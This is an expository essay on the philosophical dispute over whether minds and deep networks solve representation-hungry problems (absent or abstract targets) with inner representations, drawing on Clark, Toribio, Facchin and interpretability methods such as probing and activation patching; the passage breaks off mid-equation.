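# Representation-hungry problems and whether deep networks solve them with internal models

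## Background: the dispute over inner representation, and how networks are examined

A representation-hungry problem is one whose target is absent or abstract, so no simple signal from the target can guide behaviour. Remembering last week's quarrel and planning tomorrow's breakfast are examples. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio introduced the idea in 1994, during a dispute over whether minds use inner representations, which are states inside a thinker that stand in for things outside it. The dispute at first concerned people, animals and simple robots, but it now extends to artificial neural networks. Some networks do well at problems about things absent from their input, such as a chess position several moves away, and researchers can record and alter every number inside them as they work.

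### The standard picture of mind

Most theorists of cognition are representationalists of some kind. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, says that representations are physical, so they can cause things, and that they have content, meaning that they are about something. The standard picture needs both features. Suppose a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there. On this picture, her desire and belief interact according to their physical form, much as symbols do in a computer, and the interaction makes sense given what they are about. The connectionists of the 1980s replaced the symbols with patterns of activity across many simple units, but still treated those patterns as representations.

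The dispute over inner representation concerns only the states that cognitive scientists posit below the level of awareness, as Facchin points out in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*. Beliefs and mental images, which people know by introspection, raise separate questions, and nobody denies that public representations such as maps, sentences and stop signs exist.

Even so, the word "representation" can refer both to a state that merely correlates with something and to a state that stands in for it in guiding behaviour. Suppose a jay has hidden an acorn under a log and flown out of sight of it, and that the level of some chemical in its blood rises whenever it has food hidden. An observer could use the chemical to predict that there is an acorn somewhere, but the jay's search does not depend on it. Suppose also that a state in the jay's brain steers the flight back, so that a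 different state would have brought the bird down at a different log. That brain state is a stand-in for the acorn because it guides the jay's behaviour while the acorn sends the jay no signal.

A further question is whether the jay's brain state has content, which would make it capable of being right or wrong. Suppose a squirrel has moved the acorn, and the jay lands and finds nothing. Those who think the state has content will say it was wrong about where the acorn was. Others will say only that a state that usually leads the jay to food failed to do so this time. The dispute is over representation in the strong sense, which requires content. Those who believe in such representations disagree about what gives them their content. Some treat them as trackers, which respond reliably to the thing they represent. Others treat them as structural analogues, whose parts are related to one another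 as the things they represent are, just as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground.

The definition that Clark and Toribio adopted comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, writing in 1991. As Facchin restates it, a system is representational when

1. it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it,
2. it does so by having something else stand in for that thing, and
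3. the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

The jay plausibly qualifies. The acorn is out of sight, the brain state stands in for it, and the same memory could have held many other hiding places, with each difference in the state matching a difference in location. This systematic matching is roughly what "scheme" means here, and it excludes a one-off trigger that works for a single log. Facchin objects that requiring a representational scheme makes the definition circular, since it uses the notion it should explain. Reading "scheme" as a systematic mapping from possible states to possible situations removes the circular word but does not introduce content. None of the three conditions mentions error, so a system could meet them all without settling the dispute over whether its states can be right or wrong.

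### The cases that made anti-representationalism credible

Around 1990, doubts about representation spread beyond philosophy. Conventional robots of the time made a model of the room from camera images, planned a path inside the model and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had been building mobile robots from simple control layers, each of which ran more or less directly from sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The higher layers could override the lower ones. The robots had no central model of the room, but they still got around ordinary offices. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look again has little need to remember.

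Brooks may not have rejected representation as completely as the title of his 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, suggests. A later historical study with the same title quotes him as saying that critics often fault the paper for advocating no representation at all.

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher, took his example from the steam engine. An engine that drives looms has to keep a steady speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. One could imagine a device that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve, and such a device would manipulate representations. James Watt's governor does the job with a spindle that the engine turns and two weighted arms that hang from it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the throttle. When it slows, they drop and the throttle opens. Van Gelder described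 the arms with an equation,

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where θ is the angle of the arms, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. A second equation gives the change in engine speed, which depends on the throttle and therefore on θ. Each quantity is always shaping the other.

Some critics have concluded that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the valve moves according to the angle and, at a steady speed, the angle fixes the speed exactly. The two sides of the first equation then balance when cos θ = g/(n²ω²l). Van Gelder disagreed. The arms lag behind the speed while it is changing, and he held that the angle and the speed, which continuously determine each other, are too closely related for one to be described as "standing in" for the other. His own account of representation,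 quoted in the psychology blog post *What else could it be?* (2010), also defines it as standing in for a state of affairs. The governor fails the first condition of Haugeland's definition because the engine's speed is never absent.

Randall Beer studied cases closer to biology. He and his collaborators simulated insect-like agents whose nervous systems were small networks, and in some experiments they used simulated evolution to adjust the strengths of the connections until the agent walked or found its way to food. Like van Gelder with the governor, Beer treated network, body and surroundings as one system of mutually dependent quantities, and walking as a pattern in the whole system. Van Gelder and Robert Port generalised the point in 1995, in a passage that *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes. They held that the cognitive system consists of the nervous system, body and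 environment, all changing at once, and that the brain does not deal with the world by exchanging messages with it.

Two positions on such cases recur in the later argument. Radical enactivism, developed by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, is the view that basic perceiving and acting involve no content, and that content arrives only with social practices such as language. Ecological psychology, which descends from James Gibson, is based on the view that an animal moving through its surroundings picks up enough information from light and sound to guide its actions directly. Facchin treats both as anti-representationalist, with the qualification that radical enactivists accept that some thinking has content, as long as content isn't understood as something carried by an item in the head.

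### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of small, similar steps. The smallest part, a unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. One run from input to output is a forward pass. In training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce the error, over many examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Nobody assigns the units their roles, so finding out what they do takes experiments.

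In a recurrent network, some activations feed back into the network at the next time step. After ten words of a sentence, the network's state depends on all ten, even though its current input is only the tenth. A trace of a past input can therefore persist and affect later processing after the input is gone.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, instead receives a whole sequence of tokens at once. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, but the chess-playing transformer studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. At every layer, the network keeps a separate list of activations for each token. Attention heads carry information between these lists. For each pair of positions, a head computes a weight and copies information from one position to the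 other in proportion to that weight. A language model's forward pass ends in a prediction of the next token. The program then adds a token to the text and runs the network again, so earlier text stays available as input. A language model can therefore often look up what a person would have to remember, which complicates any claim that it keeps an inner stand-in for something past.

### Probing, patching, ablation and steering

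Researchers have been trying to find out what networks learn for nearly as long as networks have existed. Barez and colleagues mention Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 traced how a recurrent network's state changed as it processed a sentence word by word. They also mention later studies that found single units tracking quotation marks, brackets or line length.

Probing makes this search systematic. A researcher records activations on many inputs for which some fact is known, trains a small classifier to predict the fact from the activations, and tests the classifier on new inputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the classifier is kept simple to avoid trivial results. A powerful enough classifier could learn to count the objects in a picture from the raw pixels, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. Keeping the classifier simple is not always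 enough. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a comparison by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov in which probes reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on a real task and 91.9 per cent on a control task, a difference too small to be very informative. The tasks differed clearly only when Voita and Titov measured how much information it took to encode the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

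Even a good probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a small example of the difference between information that can be decoded and information the network uses. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, until it made no mistakes on test images. The network divides each image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, called the summary token here, gathers information from the others, and the network's answer comes from it.

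Huang and Chang used activation patching to see which tokens affected the network's answer. They ran the network on an image with two shapes, A and B, and on the same image without B. Then they repeated one run, replaced one token's activations at a single layer with those from the other run, and let the forward pass finish. If the answer changes, the activations at that token and layer affect it.

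In the early layers, transplanting B's activations into the image without B changed the answer from one to two, as one would expect, since this amounts to putting the shape back. In the middle layers, giving the one-shape run A's activations from the two-shape run also changed the answer to two, even though shape A appears in both images. By that depth A's token evidently carries information about the whole image, although probes could read the count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the shape tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting those tokens no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but transplanting it changed the answer only in the last layers.

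The late shape tokens look like the chemical in the jay's blood, a correlate that an observer can read but the system does not use. However, other late tokens also hold the count, so replacing one or two may leave usable copies elsewhere. The poor probe results in the middle layers need more caution, because each probe had to learn to read 768 activations from about 750 of the data set's 1,000 images. A better probe might have found more. A failed transplant also does not prove that the network makes no use of the activations. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the summary token in the middle layers, in which case later layers would overwrite the transplant.

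Patching also provides little evidence about content. The altered network answers "two" to a picture of one shape. A representationalist may say the network's inner state is now wrong about the picture, while an anti-representationalist can accept the result and say the experiment located a link in a causal chain.

In ablation, the researcher sets an activation or an attention weight to zero, or erases a pattern of activity, and checks what the network can no longer do. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used ablation to test probing by erasing the information a probe relied on and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts their finding that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. As a control, they erased the same amount at random, because almost any damage will make a network somewhat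 worse.

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations during a run. In the counting network, one could take the average activations for pictures of five shapes, subtract the average for pictures of four, and add the difference while the network processes a picture of four. An answer of "five" would be evidence that the network reads the count along that direction. Huang and Chang did not try this. A direction that works well for a probe may be useless for steering. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text, each with a layer where a probe for spatial information did well. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction at that layer had a selective effect of 33 percentage points. In the part of the BAGEL model that interprets its input, the same kind of intervention had no reliable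 effect, and a broader one across 16 directions had no selective effect. The paper's explanation is that BAGEL's spatial information is so tangled up with the model's general abilities that removing it damages them.

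## Clark and Toribio's argument about the absent and the abstract

Probing and patching can help to locate an inner state that stands in for something outside a system. An influential reason for expecting such states comes from Clark and Toribio's *Doing without representing?* (1994), which has 304 citations in Scopus. The paper replies to the champions of the robots and the governor. Clark and Toribio took the challenge seriously because it came from people who built working models, and they accepted that the models worked without representations. They objected to the general conclusion, writing that "the sceptical rhetoric outpaces both evidence and argument". By analogy, showing that people can add two and three without paper does not show that they can do long division without it. In every robot case, the surroundings supplied a suitable signal whenever the machine had to act, so the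 designers never needed a substitute for one.

### Absent targets and abstract targets

The target of a problem is whatever the agent has to think about or act towards. An absent target sends the agent no signal that could guide the task. It may be past, future, distant, merely possible or non-existent.

Facchin gives the example of buying beans today for tomorrow morning's coffee. He sees and handles many things in the supermarket, but none of the signals he receives comes from tomorrow's coffee, which does not exist yet and never will if the coffee machine breaks overnight. A problem can therefore be representation-hungry even if the agent solves it while moving around and handling things.

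Numbers also count as absent, although most people would call them abstract. Someone who works out the positive solution of x² = 9 is thinking about the number three, which has no location and cannot emit signals. The printed "9" does emit signals, but it is a numeral rather than a number.

An abstract target, in Clark and Toribio's sense, does send signals, but they are too varied or unruly for the agent to use directly. For example, the Pope's ring, robes, mitre and staff all belong to him but look nothing alike, while an exact copy of the ring in a jeweller's window does not belong to him. Such signals can be "open-endedly disjunctive", which means that only an endless list joined by "or" could describe them. The list of the Pope's belongings has no end because he can always acquire something new. Facchin also counts cases in which irrelevant signals drown out the useful ones, and cases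 in which someone recognises the same person through different senses, such as by face and by voice.

The network that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes had an abstract target in this sense. Every shape was visible, but two pictures of three shapes may share no dark pixels. A cook shopping for a favourite dish faces both difficulties, because the dish does not exist yet and nothing visible marks the flour, eggs and cheese as its ingredients.

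### The macaque and the argument

In a passage of the 1994 paper that Facchin quotes, Clark and Toribio use macaques to illustrate a hungry problem in animals. When two macaques fight, support from a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support those who groom her. A macaque is therefore wise to avoid fighting a rival it has seen grooming her. Macaques often do avoid such rivals, even long after the grooming has stopped.

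The grooming is over, and the female's help would come in a fight that may never happen, so both the grooming and the help are absent. Her rank is probably abstract, since a high-ranking monkey can show its position in many ways. Suppose that two rivals look equally strong, and that a macaque has seen only one of them grooming the female. If it avoids that one, and nothing about the rivals now shows which one did the grooming, whatever makes it treat them differently must be inside the macaque. Clark and Toribio infer that a good explanation will "prima facie" need inner representations of positions in the hierarchy and a stored memory of who groomed whom.

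The example is better evidence of memory than of a representation of the hierarchy. Seeing the grooming might simply have made the macaque less ready to fight that rival, in which case it would stay cautious even after the female lost her rank. If it became bolder as soon as it saw her lose her rank, that would be better evidence that it keeps track of who would help whom.

The general argument runs roughly as follows.

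1. People and animals often succeed at problems whose targets are absent or abstract.
2. To succeed, they need information about the target when they act.
3. An absent target sends them no signal, and an abstract target's signals are too varied to guide behaviour directly.
4. The obvious remaining source of the information is an inner state that stands in for the target.
5. The models that anti-representationalists cite deal only with targets that send usable signals, so these models offer no rival explanation.
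6. There is therefore a first-look reason to posit representations for such problems, and it is too early to say that cognition in general does without them.

The argument depends most on step 4, to which Facchin objects that the surroundings often supply the information even when the target does not. Step 5 describes the state of research in 1994, and a good enough model could make it false.

The 1994 paper also explains how an inner state would help with an abstract target. The system responds to inputs that look very different with the same inner state, and then bases its further processing on that state. Suppose a cleaner at the Vatican has orders to leave the Pope's things alone. If the ring, the mitre and the new bicycle all put her in the same inner state, she needs only one rule for that state. Otherwise she would need a rule for every object, and she would have none for the bicycle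 because it is new. Clark repeated the point in his 1997 book *Being There*, writing that it is "very hard to see" how else a system could reason about such things. *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, by Degenaar and Myin, quotes the passage and disputes it.

### A first-look reason or a proof

Clark and Toribio meant "prima facie" modestly. They wrote that it was not inconceivable that recognising objects, or reasoning about what might have been, would one day be given an "unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation", but their point was that nobody had yet produced one.

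Many later readers have treated the argument as a proof that representations are necessary. Robert Wilson and Lucia Foglia wrote in 2011, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, that a theory of intelligent behaviour without representations "faces insuperable difficulties", and they listed the representation-hungry domains in support. Degenaar and Myin quote them and set out to refute two theses, that explaining cognition about the absent requires representations and that explaining cognition about the abstract does. The philosopher William Ramsey also reads the argument as one that needs no evidence. On his reading, Clark and Toribio describe the hungry tasks as thinking and reasoning, which are already representational notions, so the conclusion follows from the description. Facchin replies that many hungry tasks do not need that description. For example, one can say that someone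 bought coffee beans for tomorrow without saying anything about how the buyer's mind works.

Facchin is right about the 1994 paper. It defines hungry problems by their target and leaves open how an agent deals with that target. If a problem counted as hungry only when the agent solved it with inner stand-ins, the conclusion would be trivial. Still, others do make the necessity claim that Degenaar and Myin attack, and a single hungry problem solved without representations would refute it. The weaker argument would stand unless anti-representationalists could explain a fair range of hungry problems at least as well as their opponents do.

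The weaker reading also makes experiments on neural networks relevant. If the argument were a proof, nobody would need to look inside a chess network to know that it had representations. As a first-look reason, it leaves open whether researchers will find a stand-in or discover that the network plays without one, in a way philosophers had not considered.

Clark and Toribio also denied that every system either has representations or lacks them. They thought the robot cases useful because these pushed people to recognise "a rich continuum of degrees and types of representationality". The governor might sit near one end, since its arms move only when the engine does. A state that groups the Pope's ring with his bicycle is further along, because the objects it groups don't look alike. A state that guides today's shopping by tomorrow's coffee is further along in another respect, because its target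 sends no signal. So two people who agree about everything a system does may still disagree about whether one of its states is a representation, because they set different thresholds for using the word.

### Regularities that a learner has to recode

Clark returned to abstract targets with Chris Thornton, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex. In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) asked how a learner could discover such a target. They pointed out that some patterns hardly show up in the data until the learner systematically recodes it.

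A lamp with two switches is enough to show the problem. Suppose the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and that all four settings are equally common. If the first switch is up, the lamp is on half the time. If the first switch is down, the lamp is also on half the time. The same holds for the second switch, so

P(on | first up) = P(on | first down) = P(on | second up) = P(on | second down) = 1/2.

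A learner who looks for a link between the lamp and either switch alone will find none. But the learner can label the switches a and b, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and recode each setting as d = |a − b|. The lamp is on whenever d = 1 and off whenever d = 0, so d predicts its state perfectly.

The problem gets harder with more switches. Suppose the lamp is on when an odd number of four switches are up. Knowing the positions of any three still leaves the chance that the lamp is on at one half. A learner who has seen 15 of the 16 settings might guess the last from the four settings most like it, which each differ from it in one switch. Flipping any switch changes the lamp, so all four have the opposite result and the guess will be wrong.

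Clark and Thornton called such problems type-2, and used type-1 for problems where the pattern shows up in the data as given. A learner could recode its data in unlimited ways, so it cannot try them all, but it can reuse what it has already learned. A learner that can tell whether two switches differ can do this for each pair, then check whether the two answers differ. These three easy steps solve the four-switch lamp problem. In the terms of the paper's title, the learner trades representation against computation, because its stored recodings save it a long search. Clark and Thornton thought that language and culture help people do the same on a larger scale.

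In the commentary *Why computation need not be traded only for internal representation* (1997), Robert Stufflebeam replied that some of their strategies for saving computation involve no representation, and that others, such as cultural artefacts, involve representations outside the head. He concluded that an anti-representationalist could accept the whole hypothesis. This seems logically correct, since someone could grant that a learner has to transform its input, as the lamp example shows, without granting that the transformed input has content. But their work makes the 1994 argument more definite. Each layer of a deep network recodes the previous layer's output, so if a network has a single inner pattern for an abstract target, a researcher should expect to find it in a layer some distance from the input.

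### Emulators that can run without the world

Clark addressed absent targets with Rick Grush, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego. Their 1999 paper, *Towards a Cognitive Robotics*, starts from a problem in controlling movement. When someone reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the eyes and joints arrive after the arm has moved on. Engineers with the same problem add a circuit that receives a copy of each motor command and predicts its effect. Clark and Grush called such a circuit an emulator and proposed that brains contain emulators too, which receive the copies of motor commands that physiologists call efference copies.

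An emulator normally works together with the senses. Grush, who later built a general theory of representation on the idea, drew on the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement. In its simplest form,

estimate = p + K(s − p),

where p is the predicted position of the hand, s is the position that the senses report, and K, the gain, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the system trusts the senses. If the emulator predicts that the hand has moved 20 centimetres, the eyes report 24 and K is 0.5, then the estimate is 22. The emulator starts its next prediction from there.

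If K is zero and the commands are held back from the muscles, the arm stays still. The emulator still receives copies of the commands, so it predicts 20 centimetres, then the result of the next command, and so on to the end of a reach that never happens. The process is now decoupled, because it runs while the arm is not acting on it. Grush explains imagined movement as the brain driving the emulator off-line with efference copies. He explains visual imagery by a similar emulator of the loop between movement and vision, and he suggests that reasoning and understanding other minds might fit the same scheme.

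An emulator is perhaps the clearest case of a representation in this dispute. According to Degenaar and Myin, Clark and Grush asked whether an inner state's adaptive role is to stand in for something outside the nervous system. An emulator is useful only because it changes as the arm would, and it can keep doing so when the arm does nothing. The governor's arms cannot simulate the engine once it has stopped. An emulator can also err, and s − p measures by how much. The system uses that difference to correct itself, and this does more than any of Haugeland's three conditions to make the emulator something that can be right or wrong. An anti-representationalist can still say that s − p is a mismatch between two signals and that nothing in the circuit is false.

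The emulator also operates during an ordinary reach, when the arm is present but feedback from it arrives late. If brains contain emulators, then representation begins inside the quick bodily skills that anti-representationalists claim to explain without it, and imagining a reach requires only a modest extension of an existing circuit. But it is a big assumption that brains contain emulators. Their usefulness in engineering explains why a brain would benefit from having one, but physiological evidence is needed to show that a brain has one.

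### What anti-representationalists have granted

Several critics of representation have accepted part of the argument. Salay, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, accepts a good deal of it in *Representation*, although she thinks that perception involves no representation. Faced with a barking dog, she says, she moves away because the situation compels her to, without first comparing a mental picture of the dog with others in memory. But she thinks some things do seem to require representing a situation to oneself, such as remembering a card's PIN at the till, imagining what might happen when making plans, and feeling regret. Thoroughgoing anti-representationalism, she writes, "cannot account for our ability to think and reason and plan". She proposes that people have two systems. The older one, which they share with animals, is for perceiving and reacting and uses no representations,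 while the newer one depends on language and uses them.

This limits anti-representationalism to skills that people exercise in direct contact with their surroundings. It also does not easily explain the macaque, which remembers the grooming but has no language. Salay herself raises a similar difficulty, citing experiments in which scrub jays appear to recall what happened, where and when. If animals without language solve representation-hungry problems, either they have representations too or some of these problems do not require them.

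Hutto and Myin also allow content in minds shaped by language, but they grant less to Clark and Toribio than Salay does, because they deny that any item in the head carries that content. The 1994 argument concerns such items, so someone could accept everything Hutto and Myin allow and still reject its conclusion. Degenaar and Myin go a little further at the end of their paper, suggesting that people may learn to think by using public symbols, such as spoken and written words, and may then exercise the skill with no representation either in front of them or in their heads. They say this "does not seem contradictory", and admit that they have not developed the idea as far as it deserves.

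Facchin, who calls himself an anti-representationalist, concedes in a footnote that some cases are at first look "extremely resistant to an anti-representational treatment". His example is dreaming, since a dreamer is not really gathering information from the surroundings and does everything in the head. He does not think such cases rescue the argument, because he regards them as exceptional. In his view, most thinking happens while people are awake and active in places full of information they can use.

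## Replies: does thinking about the absent require an inner stand-in?

Clark and Toribio challenged anti-representationalists to explain how people and animals deal with absent and abstract targets. A few philosophers and psychologists have tried, but most critics dispute the argument itself, and some of them hold that the absence of a target makes no difference.

### Whether absence makes a difference

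Degenaar and Myin argue that a thing's absence cannot turn a process into a representation of it. In their example, a woman has to walk round a sideboard to cross a hallway. One day somebody removes the sideboard, but the lights are off and she still walks the same curve, presumably because the same processes are at work in her as the day before. Removing the sideboard doesn't change whether those processes represent it, so if she was only responding to it before, its removal has not given her a representation of it.

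Degenaar and Myin admit that the example is contrived, because the sideboards people avoid are usually present. They therefore turn to visual imagery, which normally concerns things that are out of sight. Many psychologists think that people picture a thing by partly repeating what they do when they see it. Vision and imagery share many brain areas, people tend to make the same eye movements when picturing an object as when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. The theory usually holds that the perceiver builds a representation and reactivates it later. But some theorists describe seeing as skilled exploration, in which the view changes in familiar ways as the perceiver moves. They think that someone who imagines a lamp goes through part of that exploration with no lamp there. Degenaar and Myin conclude that if seeing a lamp requires no representation, picturing one need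 not require any either.

This argument is conditional. Its conclusion is only that absence gives no additional reason to posit representations, so imagery may still involve them. Whether it does depends on whether basic abilities such as perception involve any.

The macaque's caution differs from the woman's habit of curving around the missing sideboard because it fits a fact that the macaque cannot currently see. The macaque would have avoided a different rival if that rival had done the grooming, whereas the woman would walk the same curve wherever the sideboard had gone, even though it no longer helps her. Suppose instead that she hears at breakfast that the sideboard is now on the upstairs landing, and that night she steps round it in the dark, in a place where she has always walked straight. Habit cannot explain the new curve. Something in her changed at breakfast, lasted all day and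 depended on where the sideboard was. One can still ask whether that state has content, but the absence of any signal from the sideboard shows that it guided her.

Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, also doubts the account of imagery. He points out that much thinking about the absent involves no pictures, and that the account doesn't explain how people reason about hypothetical cases or deliberate about the future. He also finds it unclear how anyone could re-enact direct perception, which seems to require the presence of the thing perceived. If seeing a lamp is an interaction between a person and the lamp, then a person imagining a lamp has nothing to interact with. When the person's eyes move, something else has to produce the change that the lamp would have produced. An emulator, the circuit that Clark and Grush proposed for predicting the effects of movement,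 would do this, but most people who believe in emulators regard them as representations.

Degenaar and Myin give a similar reply about abstract targets. A small piece of iron moves if someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it. These causes have little in common, yet nobody thinks the iron's movement represents them. So an inner state is not a representation merely because the Pope's ring and his mitre both put a cleaner into it. They add that the inner state then works just as a simple stimulus would. If people can respond to a simple stimulus without representing it, it is hard to see why responding to a common inner state should be different.

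Degenaar and Myin are right that convergence alone is not enough. But the cleaner uses her inner state to decide what to leave alone, while nothing in the iron uses its movement to deal with hands and magnets. If a replica of the ring put her into the same state, she would treat it as the Pope's. Degenaar and Myin acknowledge that a state's wider role might make it representational, and say only that this would be a separate argument. That argument seems closer to the original than they allow, since Clark and Toribio described the system as basing its further processing on the common state.

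### Building the conclusion into the question

Someone who remembers last week's quarrel has a memory that is about the quarrel. A theory of memory has to explain this, but the explanation need not mention an item in the brain that is also about the quarrel. The philosopher Farid Zahnoun thinks the argument from representation-hunger confuses what has to be explained with what explains it. He suspects the argument appeals to people because they expect causes to resemble their effects, though yeast, for example, need not be light to make bread light. In 2007, Ramsey made the closely related complaint that Clark and Toribio describe the hungry tasks in representational terms.

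A defender might accept the charge and stipulate that any ability to deal with the absent is representational, and so is any inner state that contributes to it. Degenaar and Myin object that no experiment on the brain could then count for or against representations. They add that the inner states would count as representational only because they contribute to the ability, so they could not explain why that ability is about anything.

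The charge applies to careless versions of the argument, but Clark and Toribio's version depends on where the information could come from, not on any resemblance between the behaviour and its cause.

Facchin takes up Ramsey's second point, that representationalists should have to defend their view because they add a claim to what both sides accept. Both agree that behaviour depends on inner states, and representationalists further claim that some of these states represent. Students of animal behaviour similarly posit representations only when simpler associations cannot explain what an animal does. Facchin thinks associations might explain the macaques' behaviour. Animals that get on well tend to forage and sleep near each other, and in some monkeys dominance shows in stereotyped displays that even an untrained human can read. A macaque could therefore learn to connect a rival with a dominant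 female because it often sees them together.

This makes the female's rank a less abstract target than Clark and Toribio supposed, but it is a weaker reply to the problem of absence. If the female is out of sight when a fight threatens, the macaque still depends on a state left by earlier sightings, and calling that state an association does not settle whether it also stands in for her likely support.

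### Whether the information is missing

Facchin attacks an unstated premise of Clark and Toribio's argument, which he calls the informational unavailability presupposition. It holds that if an absent or abstract target does not supply the information an agent needs, then generally nothing else in the surroundings does either. If this is false, an agent could use signals from other things to deal with the target, as Brooks's robots used signals from the walls, and representation-hungry problems would not be a distinct kind of problem.

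His counterexample is a traveller called Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport, some 60 kilometres from Milan, and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been to the city, so she has no inner map of it. She takes a train to the central station, then the metro to the Duomo stop, and finds the cathedral in front of her when she comes out. For most of the journey she receives no signal from the cathedral, but she gets all the information she needs from signs, maps, her phone and passers-by.

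He gives many similar examples. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, and sudoku players write the possible values into each cell. Some wasps leave a chemical mark on places they have searched, so they don't need to remember them. Certain bacteria and yeasts prepare for a stress when they encounter something that usually precedes it. Robots with no memory store have learned to find their way through T-shaped mazes because their position relative to the walls preserved the information they needed.

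Most of these examples seem sound, but they refute a stronger claim than Clark and Toribio need. An environment can be helpful in general and still not supply enough to solve many problems. Even the Milan case has a gap. Suppose another passenger stands beside Benedetta, sees the same signs and wants to go to Turin. The two will catch different trains, and the signs cannot account for the difference. Their tickets might, but each of them bought a ticket because of where they wanted to go.

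Facchin considers a version of this worry when he asks how Benedetta knows to follow the signs for the metro and not those for the toilets. He answers with a robot cricket built by Barbara Webb, which finds singing males without an inner selector because its body doesn't respond to other sounds. He also borrows an example from Ramsey to show that a system can respond to an abstract target without representing it. A car's spark plugs fire faster whether the driver presses the pedal or the cruise control takes over. But the cricket's filter is fixed in its body, whereas Benedetta could follow the signs to the toilets first and the signs to the metro five minutes later. Facchin replies that a full account of how she selects information lies outside his purpose, since he wants to counter one argument for representations, not prove that there are none. This is consistent, but it leaves part of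 the original question unanswered.

### The sonar network

Facchin takes one of his examples from Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski, who in 1988 trained artificial neural networks to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of an echo marks it as coming from a mine, so the target is abstract. Facchin reports that a network with no hidden layer between input and output could still classify the echoes with high accuracy. Philosophers usually identify a network's representations with patterns of activity in its hidden layers, so he concludes that this network had no representations and that the echo itself must carry enough information to classify it.

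He also denies that the network's connections are representations. They stay fixed while the network runs, so they do not track anything in the input. They are not structural analogues either, because each connection helps process many different echoes, and no part of the set corresponds to a particular thing in the world.

A network without a hidden layer can only add up its weighted inputs and output "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Some problems can't be solved this way, such as predicting whether a lamp is on when it lights only if exactly one of its two switches is up. Suppose an up switch counts as 1 and a down switch as 0, the weights are u and v, and the threshold is c. With both switches down, the total is 0 and the lamp is off, so c ≥ 0. Either switch alone turns the lamp on, so u > c and v > c. Then u + v > 2c ≥ c, so the network wrongly outputs "yes" when both switches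 are up.

To the extent that the simple network succeeds, the sonar problem is unlike the lamp, and its signals can guide the answer directly. Facchin says that a representation-hungry problem turned out to need no representation, but one could also say that the problem was less hungry than it looked. Which description is fairer depends partly on how much a hidden layer improves the result. Gorman and Sejnowski also trained networks with hidden layers, and one of their two papers analyses what the hidden units did. If these networks were clearly more accurate, then some of the pattern emerged only after recoding, as Clark and Thornton would expect. Facchin gives no accuracy figure and doesn't compare the simple network with those that have hidden layers, so his example shows at most that an echo carries a good deal of directly usable information.

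### Perception and movement as hungry problems

Facchin has a further argument, which he thinks would work even if the environment were as unhelpful as his opponents suppose. Representationalists commonly say that the eye receives too little information to determine what is in front of it. A sphere of radius r at distance d fills an angle α in the field of view, where

sin(α/2) = r/d.

If a ball's size r and distance d both double, the angle stays the same, so a small ball nearby and a large one further away can cast the same image. By Clark and Toribio's definition, this makes the ball an abstract target. Representationalists also say that signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to control the movement, which makes the limb an absent target. It follows that nearly all perception and action is representation-hungry. Yet Clark and Toribio conceded that robots coordinate perception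 and action without representations, so on representationalist assumptions their challenge has already been met many times.

A representationalist can reply by withdrawing part of the concession about simple cases. A robot that swerves away from a wall has not solved the problem of judging a ball's size, and a slow robot may never face the delays that trouble a fast human arm. Clark and Grush put emulators into ordinary reaching because of these delays. But if reaching for a cup is also representation-hungry, the two sides no longer have an agreed set of simple cases to start from, and the dispute returns to basic perception and action, where Degenaar and Myin said it belonged.

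### Imagining and remembering without representations

Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2002) took up the challenge directly in *A non-representational approach to imagined action*, studying people's judgements about what they could reach. On each trial, participants held a rod and judged whether they could touch a distant object with it. The rods grew steadily longer or steadily shorter from one trial to the next. Participants never made the reach, so they were judging a merely possible action.

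One might expect people to imagine the reach and check whether the rod arrives. The study instead treats the judgement as the state of a changing system, which settles into one of two stable conditions. A simple landscape shows how a model of this type can work. Let x be the state of the system, with positive values for "yes, I can reach it" and negative values for "no", and let the height of the landscape be

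V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − kx,

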